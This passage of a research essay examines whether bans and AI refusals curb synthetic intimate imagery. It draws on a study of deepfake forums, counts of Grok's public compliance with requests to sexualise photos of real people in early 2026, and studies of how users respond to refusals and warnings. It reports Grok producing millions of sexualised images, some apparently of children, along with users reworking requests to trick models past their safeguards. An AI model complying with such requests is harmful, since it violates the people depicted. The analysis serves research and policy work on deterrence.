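Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deepfake section had 100 posts a week before the law, while two other sections had 80 and 140. Weighting the first of these by two thirds and the second by one third gives a synthetic control of 53 + 47 = 100 posts, which matches the deepfake section. If the two sections later have 90 and 150 posts, the same weights give 110. If the deepfake section then has 160 posts, it has 50 more than the researchers would have expected without the law.

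To judge whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the exercise for each comparison section, as if the event had affected that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became after April. If the event had no effect, the deepfake section would have a 1 in 27 chance (0.037) of ranking first.

| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
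|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
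| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increases are substantial. Website A's fakes section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so a gap of 737 put activity far above the expected level. Posting did not clearly fall in any section. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mostly moved activity between sites without suppressing it.

There is a strong case against deterrence and a weaker one for displacement. The new law should have discouraged posting on these sites, while the closure of a rival should have increased it by sending users over. If the closure added 900 weekly posts to Website A and the law prevented 163, the net increase would be 737, the same as if the closure had added 737 and the law had done nothing. The researchers also found no evidence that the sites were taking material down, so the study tests a law that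 abusers had heard of but had little reason to fear yet.

Posts on Website A rose above the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote, which is too early to be a response to the vote itself. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was slightly larger, at 763. Users may have been anticipating the law before the House or reacting to the British one. A new image generator could also have caused the rise, because it would increase posts of deepfakes but not of ordinary pornography, and no weighting of the other sections would remove that effect.

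The Act may also have affected the comparison sections. It covers real intimate images as well as fake ones, and some sections of Website A collect material from subscription sites such as OnlyFans. If people became more careful about sharing leaked pictures, the synthetic control would be too low and the gap too large.

The evidence from 4chan is the weakest statistically. Only ten boards, including the one for requests, were usable, so even the most extreme possible result would arise by chance one time in ten. An outage had also taken all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so some of the extra requests may be a backlog.

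Website B's results depend on labels that users choose. The closest label to synthetic intimate imagery is "Fakes", for pictures altered to look like somebody else, and it showed no clear change. The increase was in "AI-generated", a recent label that could include pictures of people who don't exist. Some users may also have replaced the "Celebrities" label on their posts with something less incriminating.

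The extra posts are also unlikely to have come only from former MrDeepfakes users. That site had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over about seven years, an average of about 134 a week, and Website A's gap alone is more than five times as large. The comparison is rough, because a post on one site may contain much more than a post on another, and MrDeepfakes was probably busier at the end than at the start. Still, the total number of posts may well have grown, and publicity about the law may have contributed by making more people aware that such sites existed.

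It is unknown whether the growth came from new abusers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted contributors as newly active if they hadn't posted in the previous two months, which includes people returning after a break and people who had done the same thing on MrDeepfakes for years.

### Why a failed ban is weak evidence about permission

Permission could increase the number of abusers even if bans don't reduce it, because permission affects people who have never tried abuse, while bans affect people who already have the habit, the tools and a circle of others who share it.

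A study that looks only at a ban can underestimate how much an assistant's rules matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people make synthetic intimate imagery in private. An assistant then starts to comply in public, and 500 more people begin making it. By the time the company bans it, 400 of those 500 have learned enough to continue with another tool. The ban reduces the total by only 7%, from 1,500 to 1,400, although permission had raised it by 50%. Even a perfect study of X's limits on Grok in January 2026 would face this problem, because the assistant had already been complying in public.

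MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum in 2018, and it had seven years to attract people who had never used that forum. Its growth shows that a ban can fail to contain a practice, but the spread of better software could explain that growth just as well as a change in norms could.

The evidence about people on the fringe of abusive groups is more useful, because they are the most likely recruits for a permissive assistant. The incel and Trump communities attracted fewer newcomers after leaving Reddit, and the least engaged followers of hate organisations on Facebook reduced their involvement immediately. In both cases, the restriction worked best on people with little commitment. A platform could therefore fail to stop its established abusers and still prevent others from joining them.

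## Grok on X: a model that complied in public

For about two weeks around New Year 2026, Grok publicly granted requests to sexualise photographs of real people. Anyone scrolling past could see its replies, including people who had never made such pictures. If seeing a model comply ever leads new people to make harmful requests, it should have done so here.

Users had pushed a public bot into abuse before. In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, and within hours users had it posting racist and sexist remarks. Microsoft took it offline within a day, too soon for anyone to learn whether seeing those posts led more people to make similar requests. Grok complied for longer, and its victims were identifiable people who could find the pictures under their own posts.

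### The edit button, the limits and the lawsuits

Users could ask Grok's public account for new images from March 2025 and for edits of existing ones about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). In July xAI switched to a model that better preserved the original person's face. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from a European research group, reports that users increasingly asked Grok to undress people, and that this escalated throughout December.

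On 23 and 24 December X introduced an "Edit Image" button, which users could press on any picture on the site, including other people's. It took them to grok.com, xAI's website, where the result stayed private unless they chose to share it. The button therefore made private editing easier, but people who wanted Grok to reply in public still had to tag it in a thread, as they had since the spring.

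On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two young girls, and xAI began to investigate. Three days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Interest in Grok's image editing surged that day, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* in The New York Times (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

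By 2 January French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, and India had given the company 72 hours to take down unlawful content, according to Fortune (2026). Musk was still replying with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people that day. On 3 January he warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would suffer the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

On 9 January (8 January in Conger and colleagues' account), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical limits meant to stop anyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, though it still produced some milder versions. Neither change applied to Grok's separate app or website.

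Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of fully clothed colleagues and friends, and told it that the subjects did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 in a second round, according to TechStory. When it didn't comply, it rarely objected. Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes missing replies, generic error messages and pictures of somebody else, and only seven messages calling a request inappropriate. A failure without an objection can prevent a picture, but onlookers learn very little from it about what the company approves of.

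Regulators opened cases quickly, though few have finished them. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X the same day. California's attorney general followed on 14 January and Canada's privacy commissioner on 15 January. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported that Ofcom has limited power over images that a standalone chatbot creates. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June, the Canadian commissioner found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent from the people in the pictures and had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

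WIRED reporters still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women through public grok.com links that month. Users had shared some of them on X only days earlier. The companies took them down after WIRED asked about them. Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced such material, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. SpaceX, which had become xAI's parent company in February, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

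On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the weak safeguards were deliberate and that X misled the public in January about what it had fixed, and it wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

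### What each count measured

Published figures for the surge range from 102 to 3 million, mainly because researchers counted different things over different periods.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok edit a photograph so that the person appeared to be wearing a bikini. Reporters found these requests around midday US Eastern Time on 2 January. Grok fully granted at least 21 of them and partly granted seven more. The count probably covers only a fraction of the traffic, since Grok posted an average of about 3,400 images every ten minutes between 31 December and 8 January. Most of the requests the reporters saw had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so data collected a day later would have missed them.

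The other counts are of images. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports an analysis by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh of what Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. According to The Star's version of the story, *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, the other top five websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

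It is unclear whether 79 is the average for each site or for all five combined. heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined figure, which would make Grok's output about 85 times the five sites' combined output. If each site averaged 79, the ratio is about 17. Either way, Grok was far ahead as a source of public images. But these figures exclude people who use an undressing app and keep the picture on their phone, so the figures can't show how much Grok added to the total.

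The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced in that time. An AI tool classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute. An estimated 23,000 of these appeared to depict children.

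An image counted as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual situation or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The researchers didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't assess consent. Their total would include a beach photograph that a woman asked Grok to retouch of herself, and an image of a fictional swimsuit model.

Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked some of the results by hand, and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. That is about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January.

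Oh's figure works out to about 161,000 images a day, Conger and colleagues' to 200,000 and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's to 273,000. These are fairly close for three separate methods, so the scale of the surge is not in serious doubt. The number of people Grok sexualised against their will is much less certain.

*Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a small Copyleaks review from 31 December, traced the trend to adult performers who had asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Almost immediately, other users began making similar requests about women who had not consented. Copyleaks sells tools for detecting AI-made images, so it has an interest in the subject.

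*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often users asked for images under other people's posts. Bouchaud, who works at AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 93% were replies to another person, and at least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. Even if the remaining 7% were all image requests, more than 70% of image requests came under other people's posts. Users can reply to strangers with harmless requests, so these figures don't measure abuse, but they make it unlikely that performers promoting themselves accounted for most of the surge.

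| Source | Dates | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to show a photographed person in a bikini | 102; at least 28 granted fully or partly |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of anyone in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million |
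| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% of 4.6 million |
| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for synthetic intimate imagery and Grok complied | 3.05% of 50,041 |

### February and March

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers a period after both limits took effect and uses a much stricter definition. X had refused the researchers access to its data, so they set up ten accounts that looked up Grok's latest public replies at random times each day. The accounts collected just over 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image generated by Grok. The team could still retrieve the images in 50,041 of them.

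An AI model examined the text and images in each conversation and flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have explicitly asked for synthetic intimate imagery and Grok seemed to have complied. To limit how many people had to look at the material, a single team member checked all of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

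The true share may be somewhat higher. If all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures were abusive and had lost them for that reason, the share would be 5.8%. The AI model may also have missed some cases. Three researchers tested it on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and it found about 98% of the real requests. That result is compatible with one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, the model would have missed about 470 cases across all the unflagged conversations, and the share would be about 4%.

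The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the users in the data who asked Grok for an image. Most of them, 669, appeared only once. The other 170 made 857 of the requests (56.2%), including 309 from the nine most active users, an average of 34 each. Repeat requesters contributed a large share throughout the period, and their true share may be higher because the dataset is a sample.

This concentration suggests that a company could prevent much of the abuse by suspending a small number of accounts. It is weaker evidence about norms. The fixed-tastes explanation predicts a committed core, but a public example could also have recruited the nine busiest abusers in January. The 669 who appeared once may have been newcomers or people with years of practice on other sites.

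Most cases (85.9%) had a single target, and 80.9% of the targets appeared to be women. The AI model that classified the targets labelled 22.7% of them as private individuals, but this figure is very rough because the model chose the right category (such as celebrity, politician or private individual) only 52% of the time. The most frequent named targets appeared in only 28 conversations each, so the abuse wasn't mainly directed at a few celebrities.

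### Why 65% and 3% don't show a fall

The figures of 65% for early January and 3% for March measure different things, so they don't prove that X's limits nearly ended the abuse. The 65% includes images of invented women in swimsuits, while the 3% covers only requests to sexualise real people. Nobody has applied the stricter definition to images from early January, so the share that would have met it is unknown. The researchers who reported the March figure say their data can't show whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

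AI Forensics provides a better comparison because it used the same measure before and after the paid limit. The share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half between 25 December and 1 January to less than 10% on 13 and 14 January. In its data, subscribers made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers kept making as many images as before, the total would have fallen by 78%, and the number showing people in minimal clothing by at least 96%. Nobody has tested that assumption, but a large fall in public output is very likely.

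Output can fall even if just as many people want the pictures. The March dataset contains only conversations in which Grok generated an image, so it leaves out every request that Grok refused or ignored. The same filter would have kept at most a few dozen of the 102 attempts Reuters counted in ten minutes. If Grok had then stopped complying altogether, the filter would have kept none, even if the same people were still asking.

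The mix of requests in the March data has the same problem. Swimwear accounts for only 5.2% of the confirmed cases, although it dominated the requests in early January. Users may have lost interest in it, or they may have kept asking without success, since the January limits targeted swimwear in particular.

The team also collected nearly 2 million conversations in which Grok replied without an image, and some of these must contain refusals. Counting the refusals would bring the researchers closer to measuring demand, but it would still miss requests that got no reply, because they collected their data from Grok's replies.

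### Did the surge begin on 29 or 31 December?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the surge in Grok's image generation to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the edit button. Conger and colleagues date it to Musk's posts on 31 December. The two dates suggest different causes, either the edit button or Musk's posts.

If the surge began on 29 December, Musk's bikini picture can't have started it. Easier editing alone doesn't seem to explain it either. The edit button had been available since 23 or 24 December and sent people to a private website, grok.com, so it should have produced an earlier rise, mainly on that site. The images that researchers counted were public. The announcement may have made more people aware of image editing in general, and the performers who posted edits of themselves may also have shown others what Grok would do.

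If the surge began on 31 December, it looks more like a response to an injunctive norm. The platform's owner had treated the craze as a joke, which suggested that those in charge didn't mind. He had edited a picture of himself, so his post didn't directly show whether Grok would do the same to a stranger. But it did tell a huge audience that the tool existed and worked. A rise after his post would therefore be as consistent with people simply learning about the tool as with the norm-signal hypothesis.

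Going by the published totals, both dates may be partly right. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days from 22 to 30 December and between 4.4 and 4.5 million in the next nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's more exact total for 29 December to 8 January is about 4.62 million, so subtracting the second nine-day total from it should give the number for 29 and 30 December.

| Dates | Images | Images per day |
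|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December | 90,000 to 190,000 | 13,000 to 27,000 |
| 29–30 December | 120,000 to 220,000 | 60,000 to 110,000 |
| 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 to 4.5 million | 490,000 to 500,000 |

On these figures, output at least doubled on 29 December and then rose at least fourfold after Musk's post. The first increase is uncertain, because it would disappear if one group had collected up to 5% more of Grok's images than the other. The second is much more certain, because even if Grok had posted all 311,762 images on 29 and 30 December, that would have been 156,000 a day, less than a third of the later average.

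A large rise after Musk's post doesn't show that the post caused it. If each request was leading to more than one new request, a craze that started in mid-December could have surged on New Year's Eve without him. Comparing the nine days before the post with the nine days after can't distinguish a sudden jump from growth already under way.

Grok may also have started granting more requests. BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)* cites a CNN report that Musk had complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator a few weeks earlier. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time, and BOOM writes that the restrictions were then removed. X and xAI instead told the Canadian commissioner that hostile users had deliberately found ways around the safeguards. AI Forensics disputes this because Grok had complied with simple, direct requests.

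Grok's output rose about 14-fold between the two nine-day periods. For looser safeguards to explain all of that growth, Grok would have had to refuse at least 93% of all image requests before 31 December, including harmless ones, even if it granted every one afterwards. Reuters found that it was granting only about a quarter of bikini requests on 2 January. The number of requests must therefore have grown, probably a lot.

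### Were the requesters new?

Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users, so a few heavy users can't have produced the surge. But those users include people who asked for harmless pictures, and Bouchaud had no record of what any of them had done before.

Some victims' accounts suggest that people copied what they saw. After a musician in Rio de Janeiro found Grok's edits of her New Year photograph circulating on X and protested publicly, more users asked Grok for more explicit pictures of her. In another case, one stranger had Grok depict a student in a bikini, and a second stranger then asked for something more revealing. These users were probably responding to requests they had just seen, but they may already have been doing the same to other women. The musician's protest also made her post more visible, which could attract abusers even if nobody's view of what was acceptable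 had changed.

Onlookers also had good reason to think they wouldn't be punished. The student and her friends reported the pictures to X and got no reply. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that the post had broken no rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't require platforms to have a removal process until May 2026. By November xAI had brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accused of making such material, very few for a surge of this size. Musk's warning on 3 January doesn't seem to have deterred many people, since Oh recorded the rate of 6,700 images an hour two days later.

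After the limits, requests should have fallen quickly if ease had brought people in, or gradually if beliefs had changed. The published figures can't show which happened, because they count only the images Grok produced. Some demand survived, since users of Reddit and deepfake forums complained about the tighter filters, but how much of it moved to Grok's app and website is unknown. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from grok.com in January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, but it didn't choose them to represent everything people make there. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way of counting abusive images on its standalone service.

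A researcher could test the hypothesis with X's own logs of what users saw and what they asked for. The researcher would start with people who had never asked Grok to sexualise anyone, group them by what they had seen, and count how many in each group later made a first such request. The count would need to include requests that Grok refused or ignored, and requests made through the private button as well as in public.

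If people who had seen only the button were as likely to start making abusive requests as people who had seen others' requests succeed, the norm-signal hypothesis would have little support. If first requests rose mainly among people who had seen Musk's post, the likely cause would be his approval or the publicity. Comparing that group with people who had seen a neutral announcement of the same feature would help distinguish between the two.

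Simple comparisons would still be misleading, because people who see a lot of abuse on X may follow accounts that post it. A better comparison is possible because Grok granted some requests on 2 January and ignored others, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with who was reading. If people who saw a granted request were more likely to make a first request than similar people who saw a similar request ignored, Grok's compliance was probably the cause.

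Even that result would not show that norms had changed, since a granted request also shows people that the method works. Ignored requests show only that other people want such pictures, not that anyone can get them. If seeing several ignored requests also made people more likely to start, their beliefs about what others do would be a plausible reason, though a survey of those beliefs would make the case much stronger. The researcher would also have to find out whether the newcomers had made such pictures elsewhere, which can't be learned from X's logs.

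The European Commission has ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

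## What a yes or a no does to the person asking

In the branching model, each refusal prevents one harmful output, which is true only if the requester then gives up. A refused requester may repeat the request, reword it or try another tool, and one who receives the image may come back for more. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from private exchanges, and most of it concerns requests much milder than those for synthetic intimate imagery.

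### Leaving the conversation

Comparing users who met a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading, because models refuse risky requests more often, and people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, separates the effect of a refusal from this tendency by using the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request in one conversation and grant an identical request in another. Which user gets the refusal is then close to random, much as in a natural experiment.

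Kireyev used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare models, and WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their chats. The analysis covers conversations whose first message scored above a very low threshold on a program that rates harmful content. Another program converted each first message into 1,024 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Two conversations form a matched pair if their first messages are close in both meaning and risk, and the model refused one and answered the other.

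Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message in the same conversation after the model's first reply. In one pair, two people sent identical requests for a violent gangster's speech to Vicuna, a freely available model. Vicuna refused the first person, who left, and answered the second, who continued the conversation.

The main estimates use every conversation, including those without a close match. For each one, statistical models predict the chance that the user continues after a refusal (m₁), the chance that the user continues after an answer (m₀), and the chance that the model refuses (e). If Y is 1 when the user continued and 0 when the user left, a conversation with a refusal contributes

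m₁ − m₀ + (Y − m₁)/e,

and a conversation with an answer contributes

m₁ − m₀ − (Y − m₀)/(1 − e).

The estimated effect is the average of these contributions. The last term corrects errors in the predictions. Suppose the models predict that 50% of users continue after an answer and 40% after a refusal, but only 30% actually continue after a refusal. The correction then changes the estimated fall from 10 percentage points to the true value of 20.

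Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates, each for one model and one sample of conversations. Seven show a clear loss of 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and six show no clear effect. The table gives 11 of the estimates. The other two, both for versions of Vicuna, are among the seven clear losses.

| Model and sample | Change in the share of users who continued, in percentage points | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
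| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | −13.4 | Yes |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | −9.8 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, ordinary sample | −7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-4o, sample chosen for risky requests | −2.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary sample | −1.0 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini, sample chosen for risky requests | −4.9 | No |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | No |
| Koala | −3.1 | No |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | +0.3 | No |
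| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | No |

The adjustment greatly changes the result for some models. Koala's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. A company that looked only at raw figures could therefore blame refusals for losing people who would have left anyway.

The loss from a refusal also depends on who is asking. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in the ordinary sample and 2.9 in the sample chosen for risky requests. People who often make risky requests may expect refusals and be less put off by them. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are consistent with this. In that sample, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or asked for something stronger. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell from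 8.2 points to 1.9, so a small number of very persistent people had probably made refusals appear to benefit the business.

These results are hard to apply to current assistants. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the loss shrank with each new version of GPT-4. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and all wrote in English. The loss may also depend on how a refusal is worded. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the loss was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, although the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of request.

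People who leave a chat also haven't necessarily given up their aim. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examines how WildChat users revise their requests for stories. When the researchers could match a request to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. Many of the people Kireyev counts as having left may therefore have opened a new chat and started again.

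For the same reason, the losses don't show how many customers a company loses by refusing. A user who abandons one conversation may return the next day. Refusals are also rare. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that they made up less than 3% of replies in samples from the same two collections. If a model refused 3% of opening requests and each refusal lowered the chance that the user continued by 17.4 percentage points, about one conversation in 200 would end early because of a refusal. Refusals could still cause serious losses for a service whose users mostly make risky requests, such as a sexual role-play app.

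### Sending the same request again

Deshmukh and colleagues also measured persistence directly. They found 275,635 requests for stories in WildChat and classed 43.5% of them as explicit, meaning they had sexual, fetish or bodily humour content. The models refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the others. Of the sensitive requests that followed a refusal, 17% were the same text resent within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed any other reply.

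People resend requests even when they got a story, often because they want another version, so the 8% is the right baseline. On these figures, about one refusal in eleven led to a resend that wouldn't otherwise have happened. This underestimates persistence because it leaves out people who reworded the request or went to another service. But it suggests that most people don't respond to a refusal by sending the same request again.

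There is only weak evidence here that refusals make people more determined, as reactance would predict. When the same person had written both explicit and other stories, the explicit ones went through 1.78 times as many versions. Refusals can't explain most of that difference, because the ratio was still 1.54 when Deshmukh and colleagues looked only at stories the models had never refused. Also, in 83% of the series of revisions that included an attempt to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, the first attempt was in the opening request.

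This looks more like latent demand than defiance, since people seem to arrive knowing what they want and expecting resistance. But they may have learned to expect resistance after models refused earlier requests for stories. A sexual story about invented characters also harms no particular person, so people who ask for one have less reason to feel ashamed when a model refuses than people who ask for a nude picture of a colleague.

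### Satisfaction and praise

People dislike refusals, whether or not they leave. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI system's replies to 18 general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group. Half of the other replies were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

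Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Bare refusals scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. When there were two refusals, adding a reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91. When there were four, adding a reason raised it only to 1.41, an increase that could have been due to chance.

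Yet participants in all five groups gave the system about the same overall rating. Only people who strongly dislike uncertainty gave lower ratings to the systems that refused. Someone can therefore resent a refusal without thinking less of the assistant, which may be why several of Kireyev's estimates are close to zero.

In this experiment, the model refused factual questions, not harmful requests. "I'm unable to answer that question" expresses a limitation, whereas a refusal to undress a stranger implies that the user has asked for something wrong, which could make the user angrier or more ashamed. Participants also had no stake in the answers and couldn't argue, reword the question or leave for another tool. Kireyev cites Pasch's study of votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with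 36% for ordinary replies. Those refusals are closer to refusals of harmful requests, but voters may prefer an answer without minding a refusal much.

Praise gives users another way to encourage compliance. Liu and colleagues used software to find messages in which users praised a model's reply. The requests behind those replies were slightly more toxic than average, and in the examples the researchers read, users tended to praise models for not refusing improper requests. In some conversations from LMSYS, the praise was part of an attempt to coax the model into something harmful. A company that trained its model to repeat whatever users praise could therefore make it more permissive without intending to.

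Refusals were no more common among replies that drew complaints than among other replies. Kireyev found that many people who are refused just leave, which could explain why refusals don't draw more complaints even if people hate them. A company that relies on complaints and praise would then hear more from satisfied abusers than from people who accepted a refusal.

### Warnings to people looking for sexual material

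The best evidence that a message can stop someone at the point of asking comes from outside AI. A team led by the Australian criminologist Jeremy Prichard set up a real bodybuilding website and placed advertisements for fake pornography sites on it. The researchers randomly sent visitors who clicked on an advertisement either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first, then counted how many clicked "enter". The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers.

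In the first trial, reported in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children. Two of the four warnings they tested described harm, either to the viewer or to the women in the pictures. Of the other two, one said that police could trace users' internet addresses, and the other said that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, reports that 48% of the people who saw the warning about arrest clicked "enter", compared with 73% of those who saw no warning.

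The second trial is closer to image abuse. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised a site that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman (*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 2022). The warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a short animation of a man uploading a picture and being arrested. In a third trial, some of the warnings encouraged people to seek help instead of threatening them (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, 2024).

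| Trial | Message | Share who clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" site, 419 people | None | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers, or harm to the women shown | Up to 62% |
| | Police can trace users | About 51% |
| | Possibly illegal, may lead to arrest | 48% |
| 2022, image-sharing site, 528 people | None | 60% |
| | Sharing such images is a crime | 43% |
| | The same, with an animation of an arrest | 38% |
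| 2024, "barely legal" site, 474 people | None | About 75% |
| | Deterrent message with a picture | 35% |
| | Offer of help | About 40% |
| | Offer of help with a picture | 47% |

Every message in the table was associated with a lower share of people clicking, and the drops are large for something that takes so little effort. Threats seem to have worked better than descriptions of harm in the first trial. But the two harm groups had only 65 and 74 people, so the weaker harm message could have had no effect, or one nearly as large as that of the threats. Fear is less likely to explain the whole effect, because offers of help also worked in the third trial.

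The trials share a weakness that makes all the messages look more effective. People who saw a warning had to click past an extra screen, and some people leave a website whenever there is another thing to click. No group saw a screen with a neutral message, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the words. Comparing the messages with each other gives safer evidence about wording than comparing them with no warning, but the differences between messages are also smaller and less certain.

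In the second trial, the warning apparently turned back the less committed visitors and left the more committed ones. Of the 177 people who saw the plain text warning, 98 went on to the entrance page, and 76 of those (78%) clicked "enter". Of the 96 people who reached the page without a warning, 61 (64%) did. After restrictions on hate groups on Facebook, the least engaged followers similarly cut back first.

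These results concern risk more than norms. None of the messages told visitors what other people do, so the results don't test the effect of a descriptive norm. A regulator's statement that something is a crime conveys disapproval, an injunctive signal, but it also reminds people that they could go to prison. Prichard and colleagues attribute the effect to visitors' perception of risk. An assistant's refusal carries no such threat unless it comes with a warning about the law or a suspended account.

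The trials also measured only one click on one day, and somebody who backed out may have found similar material elsewhere within minutes. In the second trial, people who clicked may have been curious about the pornography and had no picture to upload, so a fall in clicks needn't mean an equal fall in abuse.

### Warnings on Pornhub

A much larger test took place on the British version of Pornhub. Anyone who searches the site for a banned term gets a warning page instead of results. The page explains that the term is banned because of its association with sexual images of children. From March 2022, a chatbot called reThink also popped up on this page. It warned users about illegal behaviour and directed them to Stop It Now, a confidential service for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*.

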